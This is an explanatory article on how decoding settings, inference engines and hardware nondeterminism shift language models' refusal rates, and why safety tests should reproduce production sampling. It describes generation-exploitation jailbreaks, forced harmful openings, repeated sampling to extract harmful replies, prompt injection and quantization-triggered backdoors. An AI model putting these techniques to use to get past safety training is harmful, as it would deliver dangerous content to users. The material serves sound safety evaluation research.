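# Red-teaming under deployed decoding settings: must safety evaluations reproduce the sampling pipeline used in production?

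## What happens between a model's scores and the words a user receives?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Separate software uses these scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chatbot's reply may take hundreds of such rounds. Engineers call the picking "decoding" and the options that control it "decoding settings".

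Developers and outside testers check these models for safety, mostly by sending them harmful or manipulative requests and recording the responses. These tests also need decoding software, and the software or its settings may differ from those used in the public product. If the difference changes what the model refuses or does, a test can miss safety problems that the public product has.

An inference library, or engine, is the program that runs a trained model and produces text. Common ones are Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang. The production pipeline is everything that turns a user's request into the text the user receives, including the library, its settings, the hardware, and whatever the operator has added around them. To follow a request through the pipeline, suppose a user asks a chatbot for instructions on breaking into someone's house.

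### From the request to the scores

The library first turns the conversation into one sequence of tokens, because a chat model can only continue a sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide describes the control tokens that mark where each speaker's message begins and ends. The same sequence includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Even models built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, can use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones make such models drastically worse. Many templates end with a generation prompt, a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. These mistakes may not produce an error message, so a test script that assembles its own prompts can test a model in a format it wasn't trained on.

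The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the burglary example uses only two: "Sorry", which begins a refusal and has a logit of 2, and "Sure", which begins compliance and has a logit of 0. "Sorry" has the higher logit, but how often the user gets a refusal depends on the next steps.

### From the scores to one token

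According to vLLM's documentation, the library applies masks and logits processors, then repetition penalties, then temperature, then the rules that discard unlikely tokens, and finally draws a token at random.

A logits processor is code that changes the model's token scores, or logits, before the next token is chosen. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors* page, its usual purpose is to steer the model toward some type of behaviour. An operator might add a fixed bonus to certain tokens, or set the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity so that the output keeps to a format. Text watermarks can also work this way. If "Sorry" has a logit of 2 and "Sure" has a logit of 0, a bonus of 3 puts "Sure" ahead. If the product needs replies in JSON, a data format in which a record opens with a brace, the processor rules out both words as the first token, and any refusal has to come later,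 inside the record.

Repetition penalties can also affect refusals. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* notes that its repetition penalty includes the prompt's tokens by default, and in a chat the prompt includes the earlier turns. If the model has already refused once with "Sorry", the penalty lowers the score of that word in later replies.

Temperature comes next. It is a number T that divides every logit before the software converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, writes out in a guide to sampling. For token i with logit zᵢ,

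pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two tokens, the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" are simply exp(2 / T).

| Temperature | Logits after division | Odds of refusal | Probability of "Sorry" | Probability of "Sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 and 0 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
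| 1 | 2 and 0 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The model's weights (the numbers fixed by its training) and its logits are the same in all three rows. Temperature changes how often the less likely tokens are sampled, but never which token is most likely.

As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Software cannot divide by zero, so vLLM switches to greedy decoding for any temperature below 0.00001. Under greedy decoding, the burglary request gets "Sorry" every time.

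Two rules then discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both guard against the many tokens that are each improbable but together likely enough to be drawn occasionally, since one such draw can derail a text.

The rules interact with temperature. With top-p at 0.85 and temperature at 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.88 and meets the threshold alone, so "Sure" drops out and the model always opens with a refusal. At temperature 2, "Sorry" has a probability of only 0.73, so "Sure" stays in and the user gets it 27 percent of the time. These results assume that temperature is applied before top-p, as in vLLM. A library that applied top-p first would discard "Sure" in both cases. At temperature 2, two engines with identical settings could therefore produce refusal openings at rates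 of 73 and 100 percent.

Default settings can also mislead testers. Hugging Face's *Generation* reference lists the library's defaults as sampling off, temperature 1.0, top-k 50 and top-p 1.0, and a file that comes with the model can override the last three. With sampling off, the library decodes greedily and the temperature value has no effect. A tester who sets the temperature to 2 but forgets to turn sampling on would see the burglary request refused every time and might conclude that high temperature does no harm.

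When sampling is on, the software draws at random from the tokens that remain. For example, it might generate a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "Sorry" if the number is below 0.88 and "Sure" if it is above. The numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so a tester who fixes the seed can, in principle, repeat a run. But the same seed can produce different answers under different settings. A draw of 0.80 gives "Sorry" at temperature 1 and "Sure" at temperature 2.

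Anyone auditing logged probabilities also needs to know whether the library recorded them before or after adjusting them for sampling. By default, vLLM returns values computed before penalties and temperature, so at temperature 2 its log would show 0.88 for "Sorry" when the sampler actually picks it with probability 0.73.

### Why one early token can settle the whole reply

The software adds the new token to the sequence, and the model computes new logits from the extended sequence. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs* calls this procedure autoregressive generation. If sampling happens to pick "Sure" as the first token, the model continues from it, and a response that opens with "Sure" rarely turns into a refusal.

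*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used 330 harmful instructions to show that refusals from models of the time nearly all began alike. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases. Forcing the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent.

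Qi and colleagues also forced safety-trained models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful replies climbed from near zero to over 50 percent as the forced opening grew. When they compared the token probabilities of safety-trained and base models along harmful answers, they found the difference concentrated in the first few positions. They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers do not start giving burglary instructions and then refuse halfway, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that further training could teach it to recover from. Safety training therefore does little to change the rest of the answer if random sampling produces an opening that isn't a refusal.

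Forcing a response to begin with particular words also affects agents, meaning models that act through software tools. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a web-navigation agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused every harmful task in one test suite when its responses were forced to begin with "I can't".

In reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, refusal or compliance doesn't depend on a first-token choice between "Sorry" and "Sure". *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that their output tends to start with something like "Okay" even when the request is harmful, whether or not the model ends up giving a harmful answer. The outcome still settles early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a small classifier on the model's internal state at the first token, before any visible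 thinking. It predicted refusal or compliance with about 88 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes). The outcome rarely changed after the first 20 percent or so of the thinking. So the prompt seems to determine much of the outcome before any token is sampled, and sampling seems to affect it mostly in the early part of the reasoning. The two-token example is best read as a simplified model that compresses that early part into one step.

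### What a safety test counts

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Testers usually have another model judge which replies are refusals. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial requests that obtain the harmful behaviour. The two rates may not add up to 100 percent, because a garbled reply is neither a refusal nor a successful attack, and high temperatures produce more garbled replies. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore count only coherent refusals as refusals.

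Studies define attack success differently, as *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) points out. One team may report the share of attempts that succeed, and another the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. With several attempts per request, the second figure is always at least as high as the first. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that should not be compared. Their concern also applies to rates measured under different decoding settings.

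For agents, the action matters most. A tool call, such as an instruction to send an email or delete a file, is a string of tokens produced by the same loop as the prose, and other software then carries it out. An agent can express misgivings in its prose and still issue the call, so a test has to record both. One common test of this kind uses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes.

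These measures can come from a fixed benchmark or from red-teaming. A benchmark sends every model the same requests, like the 330 instructions above, and yields a rate that testers can track over time. Red-teaming deliberately looks for inputs and conditions that make a system fail. A red team changes each attempt based on the last, and it may vary the decoding settings as well as the wording if an attacker could do the same. A single confirmed failure counts as a finding regardless of the average failure rate. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, especially if it ran on a different pipeline from the one used in production. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) warns that a prompt judged safe in one run may draw a harmful reply under other sampling conditions.

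### The weights are only part of what a test measures

A safety score can depend on the decoding settings as well as the model's weights, though people tend to treat it as a property of the weights. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* guide confirms that changing the decoding method doesn't change the trained parameters. With the logits for the burglary request fixed at 2 and 0, the response opened with a refusal anywhere from 73 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the decoding settings. Many test reports would put those settings in an appendix or leave them out.

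Operators can also build safety measures into decoding itself. Howard and colleagues propose a gate that first decodes a few tokens greedily. If this opening matches a known refusal, the gate returns the full greedy reply; otherwise it discards those tokens and samples at the chosen temperature. With the gate on, the burglary request gets "Sorry" every time, even at temperature 2. A tester who loaded the same weights without the gate would measure 73 percent, which is correct only for the model without the gate. Some operators also use classifiers to block harmful requests or halt a reply partway through, and a test that omits them likewise measures a different system from the one deployed.

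The inference engine, the library that runs the model, is easier to overlook than settings and add-ons, which are at least visible in principle. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that identical weights can show noticeably different safety profiles on different engines. To trace such differences to their cause, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) varies the engine and the generation settings while holding numerical precision, hardware and scoring constant. One comparison runs the same in-memory copy of a model with and without a convenience wrapper, so any change must come from how the wrapper handles prompts, defaults or output. Ollama, another engine in the study, loads the weights from a differently encoded file, so in that case the study cannot fully separate the effect of the software from that of the weights.

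*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running and evaluating such models, notes that researchers have conventions for reporting datasets, prompt templates, decoding settings and seeds, but not for reporting the inference engine, the software that runs the model. It cites a survey by Pape and colleagues that found 9,018 machine-learning papers whose experiments ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36 percent named the engine anywhere in the text.

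## How much do temperature and repeated sampling change refusals?

In the burglary example, the model refused every time under greedy decoding and 88 percent of the time at temperature 1. Studies of real models have found effects of sampling that range from barely measurable to very large. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies collected one reply per request and others collected thousands.

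### Why a greedy test can miss rare failures

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.95 each time it samples a reply. If the most likely token at each step leads to a refusal, greedy decoding gives that refusal on every run, and the tester records the request as safe. But the public product samples, and its users can ask again. The chance that 20 replies in a row are all refusals is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of at least one failure. In general, if each try fails with probability p and the tries are independent,

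P(at least one failure in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure probability per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

A tester needs about 700 replies to have an even chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand. The public will see it much sooner, because agents retry failed steps automatically and thousands of people may send much the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that handles a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the service produces one a day on average.

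The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p stays the same from try to try. Broadwater (2026), who borrows the formula from reliability engineering in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that replies from a live service may be correlated, for instance through shared model state or rate limits. Because it assumes a constant p, the formula also doesn't describe an attacker who rewords the request after each refusal.

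It's also a mistake to put the average failure rate across many requests into the formula. If 5 percent of all replies are failures, every request might fail 5 percent of the time, or one request in twenty might always fail and the rest never. After 20 tries, 64 percent of requests will have failed at least once in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

Real models fall between these extremes. Howard and colleagues drew ten replies at temperature 1 for each of 1,107 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses under greedy decoding. About 5.5 percent of the replies were not coherent refusals. If every prompt had carried that risk, about 43 percent would have produced at least one such reply in ten. Only 17 percent of the prompts produced a coherent non-refusal. The gap is partly because the 5.5 percent includes garbled replies and the 17 percent does not, but the failures also seem to cluster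 on certain prompts. A greedy test would have recorded a refusal for all 1,107 prompts.

### What ten thousand replies reveal

Angell and colleagues sampled far more heavily. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's refusals). For each request, they collected one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1 from each model, and an automated judge scored them all.

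| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the greedy test but differ by ten percentage points under heavy sampling. Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than either on the greedy test, but under heavy sampling it fails on less than half as many requests. A buyer choosing among these models for a public service would have learned very little from a greedy benchmark.

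Taking the worst of 10,000 replies to each request makes it more likely that a judge's mistake will be counted as a model failure. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63 percent of requests, even if the model never failed. A constant error rate of that size can't explain the whole table, because Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B score far below 63 percent under the same judge. Judge errors might still inflate the figures for some models, since judges can be less accurate on one model's replies than on another's.

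*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. The researchers sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default in the Ollama engine. With one reply per request, the success rate had been zero under all three judging methods. With 100 replies, it was 100 percent under a keyword check for refusal phrases, 80 percent under a trained classifier, and 50 percent under a larger language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers' own informal reading of the replies put the rate at about 42 percent. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

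So the rise from zero is probably real, but at least half of what the crudest judge counted was not harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out.

Brute-force sampling is expensive, and Angell and colleagues propose a cheaper method based on importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less. They draw k replies from this version, and then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

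estimated risk = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of producing that reply, and q(xᵢ) is the unsafe version's. A harmful reply that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to produce gets a weight of 1/1,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It needs access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on a product they reach only through an interface.

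In the same estimates, harmless-looking rewrites of a request sometimes shifted the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A tester who samples one wording 10,000 times may therefore still know little about its paraphrases.

### More settings or more tries?

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that leaves requests unchanged and varies only how the software samples replies. It reports success on 89 percent of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 percent for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. Many readers could take this to mean that the model's safety training fails at the wrong temperature.

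Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the two figures were produced. Huang and colleagues sampled eight replies under each of 49 decoding configurations, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and the request counted as a success if a separately trained classifier judged that reply harmful. The GCG figure came from a single reply per request under a single configuration. A request with only a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Comparing the figures therefore doesn't establish which attack is better, and the 89 percent doesn't describe how the model behaves under any one setting.

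Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries. They used the original 100 requests, drew 49 replies under each configuration, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, where the original had stopped at 1. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20 percent under nearly every configuration and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature and with looser top-k and top-p limits.

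Part of the rise that Huang and colleagues reported therefore came from asking more often. But repetition only helps an attacker if the replies differ, and the decoding settings control how much they do. Under greedy decoding, the 49th reply will usually match the first. The attack needs both settings that let replies vary and enough tries to get a reply that isn't a refusal.

Chouldechova and colleagues also compared repetition alone with more elaborate jailbreaks. They sent each of 160 requests from another team's benchmark to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, unchanged, at temperature 2, and got at least one success on 83 percent of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the benchmark had reached 88 percent, and most had stayed below 60. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The requests were also milder than the label "harmful" suggests. One asks for tips on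 using adult dating apps, and the other team had found that the model answered 31 percent of the set on the first try.

For a red team, the rate over many tries is often the right one, because a determined attacker will ask many times. An ordinary user's risk is closer to the single-try rate.

### The average can stay still while refusals become less consistent

In the Llama 2 experiment, the average single-try success rate stayed flat as the temperature rose because changes in individual requests roughly cancelled out. At low temperatures, most requests either nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded. At higher temperatures, success became less likely for many requests, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

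Suppose that at a low temperature, a model always answers two of ten harmful requests and always refuses the other eight. At a higher temperature, it answers each of the ten 20 percent of the time. The average success rate is 20 percent at both temperatures, but an attacker who makes each request 49 times gets answers to two requests at the low temperature and almost certainly to all ten at the higher one.

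The net shift is the difference in overall rate between two configurations, after changes in opposite directions cancel. Churn is the share of test items whose outcome changes in either direction between the two configurations. In the example, a tester who took one reply per request at each temperature would expect a net shift of zero and a churn of 32 percent.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured how consistently four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters respond to harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered 876 requests from two public benchmarks at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which comes from a different developer, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flipped" if a model's five replies to it at one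 temperature did not all get the same label.

On average across the models, 7.8 percent of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. The increase was steepest for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.1 to 23.6 percent. Qwen 3 8B started at 12.0 percent and levelled off at around 18 percent. These percentages depend on the number of seeds, since sampling a sixth reply to each request could only raise them or leave them unchanged.

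Greedy decoding should have produced no flips. Larsen attributes the flips that occurred at temperature 0 partly to small numerical differences in how the hardware computes the scores, and partly to the judge. For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 flips were on requests whose five replies were identical, so the judge labelled the same text differently.

Many of the flips were mild. Across all 20 replies to each request, 24.9 percent of requests changed label at least once, but the figure drops to 11.4 percent if partial compliance counts as refusal. Stability also varied by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agreed. The unstable requests included 89 percent of the 112 about copyrighted material, 22 percent of the 118 about hacking, and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough.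 Still, instability on requests for song lyrics is less alarming than the overall flip rate might suggest.

Larsen also measured how often a single reply misrepresents the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, with all four temperatures pooled, one randomly chosen reply disagreed with the majority label for the request about 7.5 percent of the time. With the temperature held fixed, the disagreement was 1.3 percent under greedy decoding and 9.7 percent at temperature 1. The greedy replies were compared only with other greedy replies, so the low figure means that one greedy test predicts the next very well. It is not evidence that a greedy test predicts how a product behaves at temperature 1.

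The average compliance rate did not rise with temperature. It was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, possibly because less coherent replies fail to address the request. Another paper, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found higher average harmfulness at 0.7 in every model based on Llama, but no discernible effect in those based on Mistral.

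Howard and colleagues measured how often greedy refusals survive sampling, and found that only 91.9 percent remained coherent refusals across seven models at temperature 2. This apparently clearer decline shows how much a greedy test overstates the reliability of the refusals it finds, but it doesn't measure the net change in refusals. The study included only prompts that the models had refused under greedy decoding, and in that group sampling can only lose refusals. Some requests that a model answers under greedy decoding will become refusals under sampling, and an estimate of the average change would have to include them.

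Howard and colleagues also checked the prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, between 0.7 and 1.4 percent of replies to these prompts were harmful. Sampling mostly made refusals less reliable and seldom turned harmless answers into harmful ones.

A sampled reply can differ from the greedy refusal and still refuse. On prompts that Qwen2.5 refuses under greedy decoding, 43 percent of samples at temperature 2 differed from the greedy wording within the first four tokens. Most of these must have refused in other words, because over 90 percent of the replies at that temperature were still coherent refusals. The two-token example exaggerates the danger of departing from the greedy wording, because in it any reply that doesn't start with "Sorry" complies.

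### Temperature together with compressed weights

Operators who sample at higher temperatures often also compress the model. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up replies but slightly changes the logits. A public product may differ from the tested model in both temperature and compression, and each difference might worsen the effects of the other.

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families, combining three precisions (16-bit weights, 8-bit weights quantized with GPTQ, and 4-bit weights quantized with AWQ) with six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations, roughly 2,000 per configuration.

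Quantizing to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at the outset, whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Raising the temperature did more harm, mainly by making decisions less consistent. Among the vulnerable models, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0 percent at temperature 1, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. Larsen found the same pattern. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

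Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 8-bit and 4-bit compression can be reasonable for models with strong safety training. Their temperature result fits the other evidence better than their quantization result. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), even the direction of the effect differs across audits of quantized chat models, depending on the model and the method.

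An attacker can also prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, which Prasad and Pal's ordinary methods don't cover. The result for seven of nine models is therefore a reason for moderate optimism about an untested model, but a poor substitute for testing the compressed version, which takes little more effort than testing the original.

### Does the effect shrink in larger or reasoning models?

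Larsen tests models with at most 12 billion parameters and leaves open whether larger ones behave differently. Howard and colleagues test models with up to 27 billion parameters, including some from 2026. The table shows the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten sampled replies.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
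| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Larger models are not always more consistent. The largest Gemma model is the most consistent of its family, but the middle-sized one is the least. Qwen3.8-27B does worse than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B at all three temperatures, though the two also differ in age and training. Some of the prompts these models refused are harmless, so a non-refusal in this table isn't always a safety failure.

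Comparisons between model families are even weaker, because each model ran with its own rules for discarding unlikely tokens. Llama's low figures come from a newer rule, which the researchers chose because the model's usual top-p of 0.9 left nearly all its text garbled at temperature 2. Garbled text is useless to attackers too, so newer rules that keep high-temperature text readable make it more useful to everyone. A test at the production temperature but a different top-p can therefore still give the wrong answer.

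There is much less evidence on reasoning models. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models that offer it. Ri and colleagues found that a classifier can usually predict refusal before the first token, which suggests that sampling determines the outcome less often in reasoning models. This evidence is inconclusive, because a classifier can predict the usual outcome for nearly every request and still miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred replies.

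Testers can't vary the temperature of many commercial reasoning models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, notes that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting and that DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it. A test script that requests temperature zero from DeepSeek's model will run without an error but get sampled replies. Testers can still repeat a request, and for these models that is the only way to find out how often they refuse it.

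## Can the same weights and settings behave differently on another system?

Testers who want to match a public product usually copy its weights, temperature and top-p, but the copy can still produce different replies. Inference engines fill in unspecified settings with their own defaults and apply the same sampling rules in different orders, and different hardware produces slightly different logits. Most measurements of these effects come from maths, coding and tool-use benchmarks, and only a few studies have checked whether refusals change too.

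### Settings the tester never chose

When a request leaves a setting blank, the engine uses its default. The *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025), a blog post, compares the defaults of llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on ordinary computers, and Ollama, which builds on it. As of April 2025, the default repetition penalty was 1.0 in llama.cpp, which has no effect, and 1.1 in Ollama. The usual formula divides a repeated token's logit by the penalty if the logit is positive. If "Sorry" has already appeared in the burglary conversation, Ollama's default lowers the token's logit from 2 to about 1.82, and the probability of a refusal at temperature 1 falls from 88 to 86 percent.

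The two engines also differed on min-p, a rule that discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. By default, llama.cpp set this fraction to 0.1, while Ollama turned the rule off. Suppose "Sorry" had a logit of 3, so that "Sure" was one-twentieth as likely. With no other rule in force, llama.cpp would discard "Sure", and Ollama would pick it nearly 5 percent of the time.

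A tester who moves the weights to another engine may not copy the generation file that contains the developer's default settings. If so, requests that don't set a temperature run at the new engine's default. The accompanying files can also change after release. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using Kimi K2, an open model, only with chat templates newer than a particular update. Two testers who downloaded the model on different days could therefore format its prompts differently. This evidence is about tool-call accuracy, but a safety test would load the same files.

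Token limits are another inherited setting. The blog post gives 2,048 tokens as the default context size in both engines, which has to hold both the prompt and the reply. A test of prompt injection might place the hidden instructions deep inside a long web page. If the engine cuts them off to make the page fit, they never reach the model, and the tester records a safe result. Similarly, reasoning models may need tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, so if a reply limit stops them early, the judge receives unfinished reasoning and no harmful answer.

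### Temperature before or after top-p

Suppose an operator samples the burglary reply at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.95. "Sorry" has a logit of 2 and "Sure" a logit of 0, as before.

If the engine applies temperature first, it divides the logits by 0.5, which raises the probability of "Sorry" to 98.2 percent. That exceeds the 95 percent threshold, so the engine discards "Sure" and every reply opens with a refusal. If the engine applies top-p first, "Sorry" has a probability of only 88 percent, which is below the threshold, so the engine keeps "Sure" as well. Applying the temperature then lowers the probability of "Sure" to 1.8 percent. In 100 requests, the top-p-first engine would have an 84 percent chance of producing "Sure" at least once, while the temperature-first engine would never produce it.

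Transformers and vLLM apply temperature first, as does mistral.rs, according to *Sampling parameters* in its documentation. The llama.cpp server applies it last by default, according to *Sampling args in llama-server*. The table shows how often "Sure" appears with each order if no other rule is active.

| Order | Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 1, any top-p | Temperature 2, top-p 0.85 |
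| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature, then top-p (Transformers, vLLM, mistral.rs) | 0% | same in both | 27% |
| Top-p, then temperature (llama.cpp) | 1.8% | same in both | 0% |

Applying top-p before temperature keeps more unlikely tokens when the temperature is below 1 and fewer when it is above 1, so neither order is safer in general. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature never changes which tokens rank highest.

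The position of the repetition penalty also matters. vLLM and llama.cpp apply it before the other rules, while mistral.rs applies it after them. Suppose "Sorry" has already appeared once, the penalty is 1.1, the temperature is 1 and top-p is 0.87. If the penalty comes last, "Sorry" has a probability of 88 percent, so top-p keeps only that word and the penalty then changes nothing. If the penalty comes first, "Sorry" drops to 86 percent, below the threshold, so top-p also keeps "Sure", with a probability of 14 percent.

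Operators can rearrange the steps in llama.cpp with a command-line option, so even a report that names the engine may not give the order.

### How format constraints remove tokens

To keep replies in a format such as JSON, the operator gives the engine a grammar, which is a set of rules for what can come next in the reply. Before drawing each token, the engine rules out every token that could not continue a valid reply. Softmax then divides the total probability among the permitted tokens in their original proportions.

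Format constraints can make an unlikely token likely. Suppose a form field accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model assigns a probability of 90 percent to "I", 6 percent to "yes" and 4 percent to "no". The constraint removes "I", which raises "yes" from 6 to 60 percent. Format constraints can therefore affect refusals, because a refusal that doesn't fit the format cannot appear.

The grammar is also specific to a single request or product feature, so a tester won't find it in the operator's published temperature and top-p settings.

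### Why a reply can depend on other people's requests

Even with identical software settings, two systems can compute slightly different logits. Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010.

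Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI company's research blog, explains why the order changes on a live server. To save time, servers process many users' requests together in a batch. A large batch has enough work for each processing core to compute whole sums alone. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and combines their results. In the example, one core gets 1000, but two cores get 1010 if one holds the 1000 and the other adds the 4s. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so the change looks random to them.

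Thinking Machines ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results every time. The post therefore rejects a common explanation, that the order varies because the cores finish at unpredictable times. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation partly to such scheduling. In the Thinking Machines account, the calculation gives the same result as long as the batch stays the same. A tester who sends prompts one at a time to a quiet machine may therefore see stable replies and wrongly conclude that the busy public service is just as stable.

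Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

### From a rounding error to a different reply

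Rounding errors are much smaller than most gaps between logits. In the burglary example the gap is 2, so an error of 0.01 leaves the greedy choice unchanged. An error that small can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied.

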